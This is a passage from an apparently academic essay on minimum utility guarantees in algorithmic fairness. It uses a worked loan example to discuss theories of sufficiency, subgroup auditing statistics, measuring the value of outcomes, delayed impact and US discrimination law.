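Axelsen and Shields argue that participants in the debate have mixed up two parts of a theory of justice. What they call its bounds determine which claims count at all, and what they call its demands determine how to weigh the claims that do. For example, a claim that the state should provide someone with a fiancé is out of bounds, however much happier a fiancé would make that person.

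Casal's hospital case assumes that patients with enough care can still have claims about luxuries. Anyone who thinks patients cannot have such claims will not find the case troubling, but must explain why justice does not extend to luxuries. Axelsen and Shields consider three possible explanations.

One reason to accept differences above a minimum is that, beyond some point, more of the good has no value. If 100 units of vitamin K are enough, a person with 99 has a claim to more, but a person with 100 has no complaint against someone with 200, because the extra units do nothing. Money and health are different, because more of either can nearly always do some good. A screening test is closer to vitamin K, since a patient who has just had one gains little from another. But that would be a reason to test everyone who stands to benefit, not to stop at a recall of 70 per cent.

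A second explanation is that justice has a limited aim, such as giving everyone what they need to flourish. People might always gain from better health, but once they were flourishing they could not demand it from others. This explanation seems more promising, but it would require a regulator to connect a figure such as 0.20 to an aim of this kind. That would be hard, because a loan from one lender is a small part of anyone's life.

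The last explanation is practical. Campaigners sometimes narrow a concept to keep it useful, and the word "injustice" might be more effective if the very rich could not apply it to their own disappointments. Axelsen and Shields say this argument needs another argument to support it. It also seems a poor reason to dismiss complaints from applicants in B, who have barely reached the minimum.

### Standing and respect

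Relational egalitarians care less about how much people receive than about whether they can live together as equals, without some of them having an inferior status. Shields cites Elizabeth Anderson's work for this ideal. Anderson supports guaranteed minimums, but Knight explains that in her theory they are meant to bring about equality between people. On this view, a minimum is high enough only if it lets people take part in society as equals.

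A gap in error rates could damage a group's standing even when everyone receives a reasonable benefit. If a bank keeps refusing loans to creditworthy people in group B, their neighbours and employers may start to see the whole group as unreliable. Members of B may also feel that the bank does not take them seriously. Whether either happens is an empirical question, and a difference in error rates is not enough to answer it.

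Some defenders of sufficiency already allow for effects like these. Robert Huseby, whom Knight cites, sets the threshold at contentment and notes that people may find it harder to be content when many others are much better off. A regulator could account for this when measuring B's utility. Suppose B's members lose a tenth of the difference between A's average utility and their own. B's utility of 0.20 would then fall to 0.169, and the lender would have to make 146 extra loans in B, instead of 75, to bring it up to the minimum.

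With this adjustment, narrowing the gap helps meet a utility minimum. But refusing A's applicants would also count as a small benefit to B, so levelling down becomes possible again. Here the lender would avoid it, because raising B's adjusted utility that way would cost about 18 times as much as lending more in B.

### What people choose behind a veil of ignorance

Whether impartial people would accept inequality above a minimum depends on what they would choose if they did not know their own place in society. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the group's utility, while Rawls thought they would choose maximin. In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) argue that no philosopher can work out the answer alone, because real agreement involves give and take between people with different experiences. They therefore studied the question in the laboratory.

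Participants, mostly students in groups of five, learned about four rules for distributing income. They could choose the highest average income, the highest possible minimum income, the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, or the highest average with a limit on the gap between the highest and lowest incomes. A group that chose either of the last two rules also had to set the level of the minimum or the limit. Everyone had to agree before learning which income they would receive. The experimenters then assigned incomes at random and paid participants accordingly.

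The groups were able to agree. More than three quarters chose the highest average with a floor, and hardly any chose Rawls's rule. Grzegorz Lissowski, Tadeusz Tyszka and Włodzimierz Okrasa repeated the early experiments in Poland and found that the same compromise was the most popular.

The next table applies the four rules to groups A and B when the lender can make only 800 loans. The floor of 0.20 and the maximum gap of 0.20 are illustrative.

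| Rule | Utility of A | Utility of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.340 |
| Highest average with a floor of 0.20 | 0.446 | 0.20 | 0.323 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most 0.20 | 0.415 | 0.215 | 0.315 |
| Highest possible floor | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.279 |

The second rule applies a minimum guarantee to applicants' average benefit and leaves out the lender's profit. Most of the laboratory groups preferred a rule of this type even though they could have limited inequality directly. This is some evidence that people can accept inequality above a floor they helped to set.

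The experiments are weaker evidence about demographic groups. Their floor protected whoever drew the lowest income, whereas a group guarantee protects a group's average. Chance determined each participant's income, so no one had to accept a low income that resulted from race, sex or a history of unfair treatment. Real applicants also know which group they belong to. Frohlich and Oppenheimer raise a similar concern that a rule that seems fair before people know their income may irritate them once they know what they have earned and what they must pay in tax.

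The experiments also had no counterpart to a wrongful refusal or detention. To learn how people weigh errors against benefits, researchers could show participants the lender's results and ask them to choose between a minimum utility, a cap on errors and equal error rates, without telling them whether they would be in A or B. They could then repeat this with the court's results, where some participants might accept a much lower average for a smaller chance of being jailed by mistake.

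## Does a guarantee for the group protect the people in it?

A minimum average utility for a group does not guarantee any particular member a benefit. When the lender meets a minimum of 0.20 for group B, nobody in B ends up with a utility of exactly 0.20. Of the group's 1,000 applicants, 225 borrow and repay, gaining 1 each, while 50 borrow and default, losing 0.5 each. The lender turns the other 725 away. A guarantee based on the average can also mislead a regulator about which group needs help.

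### How an average can mislead

Hertweck and colleagues imagine two groups whose members each need a certain amount of a resource to survive. In group 1, 95 per cent have slightly more than they need and the rest have far too little. In group 2, 95 per cent fall slightly short and the rest have far more than they need. The table uses invented figures and assumes each person needs 10 units.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
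|---|---|---|
| Most members | 95 people with 10.2 units | 95 people with 9.8 units |
| Other members | 5 people with 1 unit | 5 people with 20 units |
| Average | 9.74 | 10.31 |
| Share with enough | 95% | 5% |

A regulator who required an average of 10 would pass the group in which 95 out of 100 people are starving. Group 1 would fail by 26 units in total. The decision maker could comply by giving those units to people who already have enough, whereas bringing the five hungry people up to 10 would take 45 units.

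People in better-off groups can also be overlooked when only the group's average counts. Group A has 200 applicants with a 0.6 chance of repaying, who would gain as much from a loan as applicants in group B with the same chance. A minimum of 0.20 gives the lender no reason to approve any of them, because loans to A's 600 best applicants already raise the group's average to 0.51. Maximin has the same weakness when applied to group averages.

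### Counting the people who fall short

Most theories of justice concern what each individual should have. No real decision system gives everyone that, so Hertweck and colleagues propose judging systems by "approximate justice". An auditor should check how many people fall short and whether they come mainly from one group. Both checks are necessary. If 95 per cent of people have enough but the rest all belong to the same group, the total looks good despite the bias. If only 1 per cent of each group have enough, there is no bias between groups, but almost everyone is in need.

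For the comparison between groups, they replace average utility with the share of members whose utility u is above a threshold t. Requiring equal shares would again allow levelling down, so they also consider a minimum share, s:

P(u > t | group a) ≥ s for every group a.

Hertweck and colleagues interpret the minimum rate constraints of Mittelstadt and colleagues this way, as a test of whether a system's failures fall too heavily on any group. This is more charitable than taking the constraints to mean that a group has enough when its average is high enough, which is the mistake in the table. With s at 90 per cent, the test would allow one group to reach 100 per cent and another only 90. Anyone who thinks that difference is unjust should require equal shares instead.

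In the loan example, a regulator could count the applicants who can expect to gain from a loan and require the lender to approve at least 90 per cent of them in each group. Group A has 800 such applicants and B has 500. Under the minimum utility of 0.20, the lender approves 75 per cent of them in A and 55 per cent in B. To reach 90 per cent, it must approve 120 of the applicants at 0.6 in A and 250 in B. Its earnings fall to 486, and the groups' utilities rise to 0.56 and 0.27.

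Counting people works best when being slightly below the threshold is as bad as being far below it. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of a pill that cures only at the full dose. A smaller amount of money or food still helps, so counting people is open to the objection critics raised against Frankfurt, that it favours those just below the line. A regulator could also set a minimum for the average utility of the worst-off 5 per cent of each group, a measure Hertweck and colleagues suggest for maximin.

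### Subgroups below the minimum

Group averages can also hide how a rule treats subgroups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule that approves only Black men and white women. If all four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the rule approves half of each race and half of each sex. The next table adapts this example to a minimum utility of 0.20.

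| Average utility | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| White applicants | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both races | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A system that benefits only Black men and white women can meet a minimum set for each race and each sex, while Black women and white men get nothing. Requiring equal error rates across races and sexes doesn't prevent this either. A high minimum gives some protection to large subgroups but none to small ones. For example, a hospital could find 80 per cent of cancers among women while finding none in a subgroup that has a fifth of the cases.

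If every subgroup meets a minimum, the larger groups must meet it too, because a group's average is a weighted average of its subgroups' averages. But auditors often leave out subgroups with very little data, and these can still bring a larger group's average below the minimum. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) recommends monitoring both subgroups and larger groups for this reason.

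No regulator can protect every conceivable subgroup. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a rule gets wrong form a subgroup with an error rate of 100 per cent. Someone therefore has to define the protected subgroups in advance, for example as combinations of legally protected characteristics. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 such combinations from three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. An audit of 100,000 people would include an average of 39 from each.

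### Lower standards for smaller groups

Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population, and limit the result. This weighting has a statistical basis, since estimates for small groups are unreliable. Himmelreich and colleagues object that it also lowers the moral standard for those groups. With a limit of 0.01, a subgroup that makes up less than 1 per cent of the population has no protection, even if the system gets every decision about it wrong. This violates what they call minimal justice, the principle that the standard should not be lower for disadvantaged groups.

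The weighting can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model's accuracy is 70 percentage points lower for a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the data. The weighted gap is 0.007, so the model passes. If the developer gathered more data and the subgroup's share rose to 20 per cent, the weighted gap would be 0.14 and the same model would fail.

Himmelreich and colleagues also want a measure to be consistent with the idea of fairness it is based on. They criticise a measure by Molina and Loiseau that is based on equality but allows severe discrimination if few enough people are likely to face it. An absolute minimum avoids these exceptions because the same standard applies to every group, whatever its size. The remaining difficulty is finding out whether a small group has reached the minimum.

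### What 50 people can establish

Suppose an auditor checks decisions about n people from a group and observes a success rate of m. Himmelreich and colleagues calculate a margin of error,

1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

and describe two ways to use it. An optimist presumes that the group meets the minimum unless m plus the margin is below it. A pessimist presumes that it does not until m minus the margin is above it. With 50 people and a minimum of 0.70, the results are as follows.

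| Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.67 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.71 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.89 | Pass | Pass |

The observed rate is 0.75, but its one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is about 0.65, so the audit has not established that the minimum of 0.70 is met or that it is violated. With the same observed rate, the auditor would need about 200 people to establish that it is met.

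The choice of test determines who bears the uncertainty. The optimist's test may leave members of a small group with poor decisions that nobody can prove are poor, while the pessimist's test may block a system that serves them well. Only the optimist's test lets a developer benefit from having little data. Himmelreich and colleagues found that, across 18 datasets, results under both tests tended to improve with the number of people from the weakest subgroup. However, they measured accuracy partly on people whose data was used to train the models, so this is weak evidence about new applicants.

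The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If all three decisions in a group of three are right, it gives a margin of zero, so even the pessimist would pass the group. An exact calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.37.

Testing more groups also produces more false failures. If 100 groups were all exactly at the minimum, the optimist's test would wrongly fail about five of them. A standard correction divides the permitted 5 per cent error rate by the number of groups, which roughly doubles the margin for 100 groups. Himmelreich and colleagues do not work out how to handle overlapping groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) calculates lower bounds that hold for many groups at once by repeatedly resampling the data.

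### Large audits and small subgroups

Even a large audit can miss a badly served subgroup if it reports only the overall failure rate. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) considers a system with a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent. The system fails 15 per cent of a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of the population, and 2 per cent of everyone else. Because the overall rate is low, an audit of 400 people passes the system with a probability of 0.849, and an audit of 1,600 is almost certain to pass it. An auditor who sampled groups in proportion to their size would need 31,200 people to reliably certify a subgroup this small when its failure rate is acceptable. Sampling more heavily from small groups would reduce that number.

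Real audits often have little data on some groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) includes a comparison of recall between racial groups based on 43 hospital stays in one group and 31 in another, and those 31 stays came from only 24 patients. The paper also reports that running the same models under different numerical settings changed 6 of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts that sampling error had left unsettled, and none of the other 43.

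Some groups are too small for a test to detect even the worst treatment. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a system refuses 90 per cent of people overall, a subgroup must have at least 35 members, all refused, before their test of equal approval rates can detect a disadvantage. A guaranteed minimum has a similar limit, because an auditor would need at least 29 applicants, all refused, to show that a group's approval rate is below 10 per cent.

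Developers can take this uncertainty into account during training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) presents a method that largely ignores a subgroup's gap unless the gap is bigger than chance could easily explain. The method keeps a model from sacrificing performance to correct random noise, and gave a better trade-off than existing methods in tests with sparse subgroups. But a badly served group that is too small to pass the statistical test would get little help.

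It would be better to report such a group as undecided than as passing. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds a similar option into an algorithm, which returns "No Solution Found" if it cannot meet a requirement with the necessary confidence. An algorithm that always gave this answer would be safe but useless, so the paper also proves that with enough data its algorithm will find an acceptable model if one exists. Until there is enough data, the decision maker can gather more or have people review each decision about the group's members.

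### Testing groups against a target

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, define a group's disparity as its average on some measure minus a target. A regulator could adapt their method to minimum guarantees by using utility as the measure and the required minimum as the target.

Their method gives every person in the sample a weight, then finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the group's average equal the target. In the example with 50 people, each starts with a weight of 0.02. To bring the observed rate from 0.75 to 0.70, the weight on each success must fall to about 0.0187 and the weight on each failure must rise to 0.024. The test statistic measures the size of this change as

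−2 × Σ log(n × pᵢ),

where pᵢ is person i's new weight. The result here is about 0.62, well below the 2.71 needed to establish the minimum with 95 per cent confidence. Such a small change means that chance could easily explain the difference between 0.75 and 0.70.

The method does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. In simulations with at least 2,000 observations, its 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true disparities 94 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for a resampling method. A simplified version was thousands of times faster than resampling.

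However, the standard certification procedure is unsuitable for checking a minimum. Tang and colleagues issue a certificate of fairness whenever the data are consistent with zero disparity, so a group can pass because there is too little data to reveal a disparity, as under the optimist's test. A group far above the target can also fail, even though it meets the minimum. Their one-sided test avoids both problems if the regulator presumes that the group is at or below the minimum and requires evidence that it is above.

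They also applied the method to the positive predictive value of COMPAS, which was between 1.8 and 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, but significantly lower for Black women than for white defendants. This comparison used another group's result as the target, whereas a regulator enforcing a minimum would use a fixed number.

### When the population changes

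Even a well-established audit result describes only the people in the audit, and later applicants may differ. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study what happens when a group's base rate changes but the people with each outcome otherwise look the same. For example, fewer applicants might repay, while those who do repay have the same mix of incomes and past debts as earlier repayers. They prove that in this case a fixed rule's error rates stay the same, while its approval rate and positive predictive value can change.

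Utility changes as well. With a minimum of 0.20, the lender's false negative rate in B is 55.9 per cent and its false positive rate is 10.2 per cent. If B's base rate fell from 51 to 40 per cent, both error rates would stay the same, but B's utility would fall to

0.40 × 0.441 − 0.5 × 0.60 × 0.102 = 0.146.

The lender could not fix this by making more loans. Even if it approved everyone in B who could still expect to gain, the group's utility would reach only 0.197. The lender could still meet a requirement for equal error rates or minimum recall after this kind of change, which is an advantage over a utility minimum, but those measures would not show that B's applicants had become worse off.

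The lender can detect the change before any loans fall due. B's approval rate would drop from 27.5 to 23.8 per cent, and because the lender knows the error rates, it can calculate from this that the base rate is now 40 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to reset thresholds when a decision maker wants equal approval rates, and a lender could do the same for a minimum utility. But this works only if repayers and defaulters still look the way they did. In a recession, people with good records may start to default, and the old error rates would no longer apply.

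## Can the utility of a decision be measured?

The utility figures in the loan example depend on three invented values: a borrower gains 1 by repaying, loses 0.5 by defaulting and gets 0 after a refusal. An auditor who only counts errors does not need these values. To check a utility guarantee, someone has to put a value on each outcome, decide whether that value is the same for every kind of person, and choose the period over which to add up the effects. If these choices are wrong, the guarantee can harm the group it is meant to protect.

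### When a default costs the borrower more

Suppose the borrower actually loses 2 from a default, perhaps because a bad credit record makes it hard to rent a home. A borrower with repayment chance p then expects to gain p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, which is also what the lender expects to earn. A loan at p = 0.9 is still worth 0.70 to the borrower, but a loan at p = 0.6 now leaves the borrower worse off by 0.20 on average.

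| Lending to group B | B's utility if a default costs 0.5 | B's utility if a default costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 loans at 0.9 (the lender's original rule) | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus 75 loans at 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus all 300 loans at 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.08 |

If a regulator believed the lower cost and required a minimum utility of 0.29, B's reported utility would rise from 0.17 to 0.29, but its true utility would fall from 0.14 to 0.08. A regulator using the correct cost would find that no lending rule can give B more than 0.14.

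Requiring equal false negative rates would do at least as much harm. The lender would make the same 300 loans in B and refuse about 35 of A's best applicants, so A's utility would fall from 0.42 to 0.40 and B's from 0.14 to 0.08. The error rates would not reflect these losses, because they do not depend on the cost of a default.

A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. A loan with a 0.6 chance of repayment benefits the borrower if a default costs less than 1.5, so a regulator who only wants to know whether more lending would help B needs to know only whether the cost is below 1.5. Setting a minimum utility for B requires a more precise estimate, since B can reach 0.20 only if a default costs less than about 1.14.

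### Finding out what outcomes are worth

Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, call for explicitly defining and measuring what decisions are worth to the people they affect. They point out that a wrongful refusal often does more harm to people with few other opportunities. But in their experiments on lending, hiring and health data, they chose the values themselves, and they acknowledge that such values may be contested or badly estimated.

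The value of an outcome can also vary within a group. In their work on rides to court, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give a hypothetical formula for the value of each decision,

(a + c₁y) × (1 + c₂f),

where a is 1 if the client gets a ride, y is 1 if the client appears in court, and f is 1 if the client often encounters the police. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the importance of appearing and the extra weight for frequent encounters. The risk of arrest after a missed hearing is greater for someone the police often stop. If c₁ is 4 and c₂ is 0.5, a ride followed by an appearance is worth 7.5 for such a client and 5 for anyone else.

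The benefit of a ride also depends on what would have happened without it. A client whose chance of appearing rises from 40 to 90 per cent gains far more than one whose chance rises from 95 to 97. Similarly, if a loan applicant could borrow elsewhere at a slightly higher price, an approval is worth only the difference in price.

A randomised trial can estimate these effects. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues calculate how many participants are enough to find a nearly optimal policy. In the simplest case, this number is roughly proportional to the number of kinds of people times the number of possible decisions, and it quadruples when the permitted error is halved. Adding a preference for equal spending across groups does not change the number they calculate.

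A trial shows what happens to people, but someone still has to judge how much it matters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a way to combine the priorities of several stakeholders. The method represents each person's priorities as a vector of weights, scales the vectors to the same length and averages them. If one person's weights on two goals are 0.6 and 0.8 and another's are 1 and 0, the combined weights are 0.8 and 0.4. Scaling stops anyone from gaining influence by claiming to care more, but it also discards real differences in how much people care. The combined weights can be used to rank policies, but they do not show what level of benefit is enough.

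*An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) asks people to compare pairs of individuals, for example by judging whether both should get the same outcome. It deliberately does not ask what outcome either person should get. A designer could use the answers to constrain how a system treats one person relative to another, but not to choose a minimum utility, such as 0.20.

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) questions whether collecting preferences is enough for democratic control of an algorithm. People may not have fixed preferences about the options, their preferences may not capture everything they value, and the average preference may not be best for the group. For instance, an applicant in B who has to choose between two approval rules cannot say that the real problem is the interest rate.

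Comparing one person's well-being with another's is hard. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, conclude that no way of valuing outcomes will be acceptable to everyone, and that promoting one as correct is a political act. Agencies often avoid the problem by measuring something concrete, such as months in work or money spent. These measures are easier to audit, but they may mean different things for different groups.

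### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

The best-known example comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that helped choose patients for extra care. The system was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that, at hospitals using the score, patients in the 97th percentile or above automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors helped decide about those between the 55th and 96th. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The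 health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients' costs understated their needs.

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that without the bias the figure would have been 46.5 per cent. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of costs and health. This version reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

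A minimum guarantee based on the same records would have had the same problem. A hospital that promised extra care to at least 80 per cent of high-cost patients in each group could keep that promise while overlooking many Black patients who were just as ill but had lower costs. An error rate based on costs would also have this fault, because a sick patient with low costs would not count as a missed case.

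Baumann studied a similar problem in a simulated bank whose repayment records were skewed in favour of men. Only two of the remedies tested worked against the bias: leaving sex out of the model, and adjusting decisions so that men and women had equal approval rates. Unlike error rates, approval rates can be checked without repayment records.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a utility minimum can be easier to check than an error rate. Under the original rule, the lender's records for B contain 180 repayments and 20 defaults. If a refusal is worth 0 to everyone, B's utility is (180 − 0.5 × 20)/1,000, or 0.17, and the auditor can calculate this without knowing how many of the 800 refused applicants would have repaid. B's false negative rate does depend on that number, and without predictions about those applicants, it could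 be anywhere from 0 to 82 per cent.

A false negative rate calculated only from approved applicants is meaningless, because everyone in that sample who repaid got a loan, so the rate is zero in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a lender measuring equal opportunity this way will find a gap of zero, however large the true gap is.

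A utility minimum loses its advantage over equal error rates if a refusal does more harm to applicants who would have repaid than to those who would have defaulted, because the auditor then has to know how many of each the lender refused. To raise group B's utility, the lender must also predict which refused applicants would benefit from a loan.

Lenders can fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions, but this can introduce a new bias. Suppose the model underestimates refused applicants' chances of repaying by 10 percentage points in both groups. The estimated base rate is then 68 per cent instead of 72 in A, and 43 per cent instead of 51 in B. The error in the base rate is twice as large in B because the lender refuses 80 per cent of applicants there and 40 per cent in A. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the general rule that the error in each group's base rate is its refusal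 rate times the average prediction error among refused applicants.

They estimate this prediction error by giving more weight to approved applicants who resemble the refused ones. This works only if the lender has approved some similar applicants in the past, so their algorithm encourages approvals that would improve its predictions. In partly simulated tests, it was about as fair and effective as an algorithm that had data on every outcome.

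If the lender approved 50 of B's 800 refused applicants at random, it would expect to lose about 38. Those 50 borrowers would gain about 6 in total if each default meant a loss of 0.5 for the borrower, but would lose about 38 if it meant a loss of 2.

Courts face the same problem as lenders. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a court that detains someone before trial cannot observe what that person would have done if released. The false positive rate depends on this unobserved outcome, because it counts detained people who would not have reoffended.

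### Choosing a period

Both figures for the harm of default in the loan example could be right, but for different periods. Suppose a default reduces the borrower's utility by 0.5 in the first year and by another 0.3 in each of the next five, while the whole benefit of repaying comes in the first year. A one-year audit would find that loans at 0.6 help borrowers, but a six-year audit would put the harm of default at 2 and find that these loans hurt borrowers.

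The result depends on how much less weight later years are given. If each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before, the harm from a default is about 1.61 and a loan at 0.6 is still harmful on average. At 85 per cent, the harm is about 1.45 and the loan is slightly beneficial. Card and Smith note that common parity measures consider only the immediate consequences of a decision, which amounts to giving the future no weight. These measures also leave out people who are not being assessed, such as a borrower's family.

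Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed how a fairness rule can harm a group after the decision. In their model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default. The change in a group's average score is

Σ π(x) × τ(x) × Δ(x),

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in a borrower's score. If the lender approves the highest scores first, the group's average rises at first but may eventually fall, because each further borrower is less likely to repay. "Active harm" means that the group's average ends up lower than if nobody in the group had borrowed.

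A lender that only maximises profit never causes active harm in this model, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. A lender that must approve equal shares of both groups can cause it under two conditions:

- Lending to the disadvantaged group at the rate that is most profitable in the other group would lower the disadvantaged group's average.
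- The disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population that the lender would rather make bad loans there than give up good loans in the larger group.

The loan example meets the first condition if a default counts as a loss of 2. The lender's preferred approval rate in A is 60 per cent, and B's average utility is negative if the lender approves more than about 57 per cent of B. With groups of equal size, a lender that had to equalise approval rates would choose 50 per cent, which gives B an average utility of 0.08. If B made up less than about 39 per cent of applicants, the lender would choose 60 per cent instead, and B's average utility would fall to −0.03.

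Equal opportunity can similarly cause active harm, but in this example it would do so only if B made up less than about 23 per cent of applicants, and B's utility would then be just below zero. Liu and colleagues also show that equal opportunity can reduce lending to a disadvantaged group, as in the earlier example where the bank refused certain repayers in group D.

"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" tested the rules on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, assuming that a repayment adds 75 points and a default removes 150. A default therefore lowered a borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raised it, as in the changed loan example. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score. When it cost ten times as much, the bank lent more cautiously and the average no longer fell. Equal opportunity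 did not lower the average in either case.

Measurement error makes fairness rules more attractive. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends too little to that group, so a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help.

Liu and colleagues suggest raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. A minimum guarantee does the reverse, maximizing profit while keeping the group's utility above a set level. With the original default cost, a lender willing to give up 15 in profit could raise B's utility to 0.20 by making the same 75 extra loans that a minimum of 0.20 would require.

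Their model covers one round of lending, and in its basic form a refusal has no effect on the applicant.

### Short-term losses and long-term gains

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, May 2026) extends this kind of model to many rounds. Its fairness rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the lender's decisions. The paper defines the price of fairness as the largest share of its earnings the lender could lose by obeying the rule.

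In a single round, that price can approach 100 per cent as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero, even when the groups' scores are almost identical. Over many rounds, it can be close to zero because the lender invests in people whose scores should improve, including some on whom it expects to lose money at first. Most of them eventually reach the top score, and the later profits outweigh the early losses.

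The applicants at 0.6 in the loan example are candidates for this kind of investment. Suppose that those who repay move up to 0.9 for their next loan, while those who default get no more loans. The lender expects to lose 0.20 on the first loan and earn 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on the second, a net gain of 0.22. The investment fails if successful borrowers take their improved records to another bank. If borrowers lose 2 by defaulting, nobody in the example is a candidate, because every loan that loses money for the lender also harms the borrower on average.

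The long-term theorems depend on strong assumptions. One version requires failures to be rare among the people the lender selects and to become much rarer as their scores rise. Another assumes the lender can observe several attempts by each person before updating the score. Under both, the gap can be at least as large as the part that comes from people the lender never selects. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, investment earned more than the alternatives and narrowed the gap, even though the simulated success rates violated one of the assumptions.

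These results concern gaps between groups and do not show what a minimum guarantee would cost the lender. In a single round, however, if a rule that limits the gap gives B a certain average score, guaranteeing that score for B alone cannot cost the lender more than the rule does, because the lender could meet the guarantee by following the same rule. The guarantee may cost much less, since the lender no longer has to hold back A's progress.

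### The values hidden in error rates

Supporters of utility guarantees can reply that using error rates also places unstated values on outcomes. Gupta and colleagues point out that maximising accuracy is the same as valuing every correct decision at 1 and every mistake at 0, so a missed cancer counts the same as a false alarm. Equal opportunity leaves out harm to defaulters, as the utility matrix showed, so an auditor who relied on it would miss B's loss when the harm of a default is set at 2. Supporters are right that parity is not neutral, but it only requires assuming that an approval is worth the same to would-be repayers in both groups, without putting a figure on that worth.

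Stating the values openly lets applicants challenge them, but it also lets the decision maker manipulate them. A lender that claimed defaults did borrowers no harm could report B's utility as 0.18 when it was really 0.14. Someone other than the lender should therefore set the values, and the regulator should check the guarantee against a plausible range. If the harm from a default is known only to be between 0.5 and 2, the regulator can safely promise B a minimum of at most 0.14.

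## Is a minimum guarantee compatible with discrimination law?

The cheapest way for the lender to give group B a utility of 0.20 is to lower B's threshold and leave A's unchanged. If the groups differ by race or sex, American law generally forbids this, and European law allows it only within narrow limits. A lender that reaches the minimum another way can still face a discrimination claim, because courts compare groups with each other, and A may be doing far better than B.

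### Group thresholds as disparate treatment

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a rule that doesn't use the characteristic but harms one group more than others. Setting a different threshold for each group is disparate treatment. A rejected applicant from group A with a 0.6 chance of repaying could show that the lender would have approved the same application from someone in group B.

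The law is most explicit about hiring. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for employers who want to help a disadvantaged group. It also appears to cover tests whose scores mean different things for different groups, as COMPAS scores did for women and men, so an employer with such a test would have to find a better one rather than adjust its scores by group.

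Courts have sometimes allowed different physical fitness standards for men and women. In 2016, a federal appeals court held in Bauer v. Lynch that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the two standards were equally demanding. The court relied on physiological differences between the sexes, so its reasoning gives little support to setting different cut-offs for different groups on a forecast of job performance.

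The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending but allows special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to borrow. These programmes were the most obvious legal way to give B extra loans. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) largely removed this option with a rule, summarised in its *12 CFR Part 1002*, that stops creditors from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

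### Meeting a minimum and failing four-fifths

In Griggs v. Duke Power, decided in 1971, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and a test score, neither of which had much to do with doing the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the three steps of a claim:

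1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less disparate impact.

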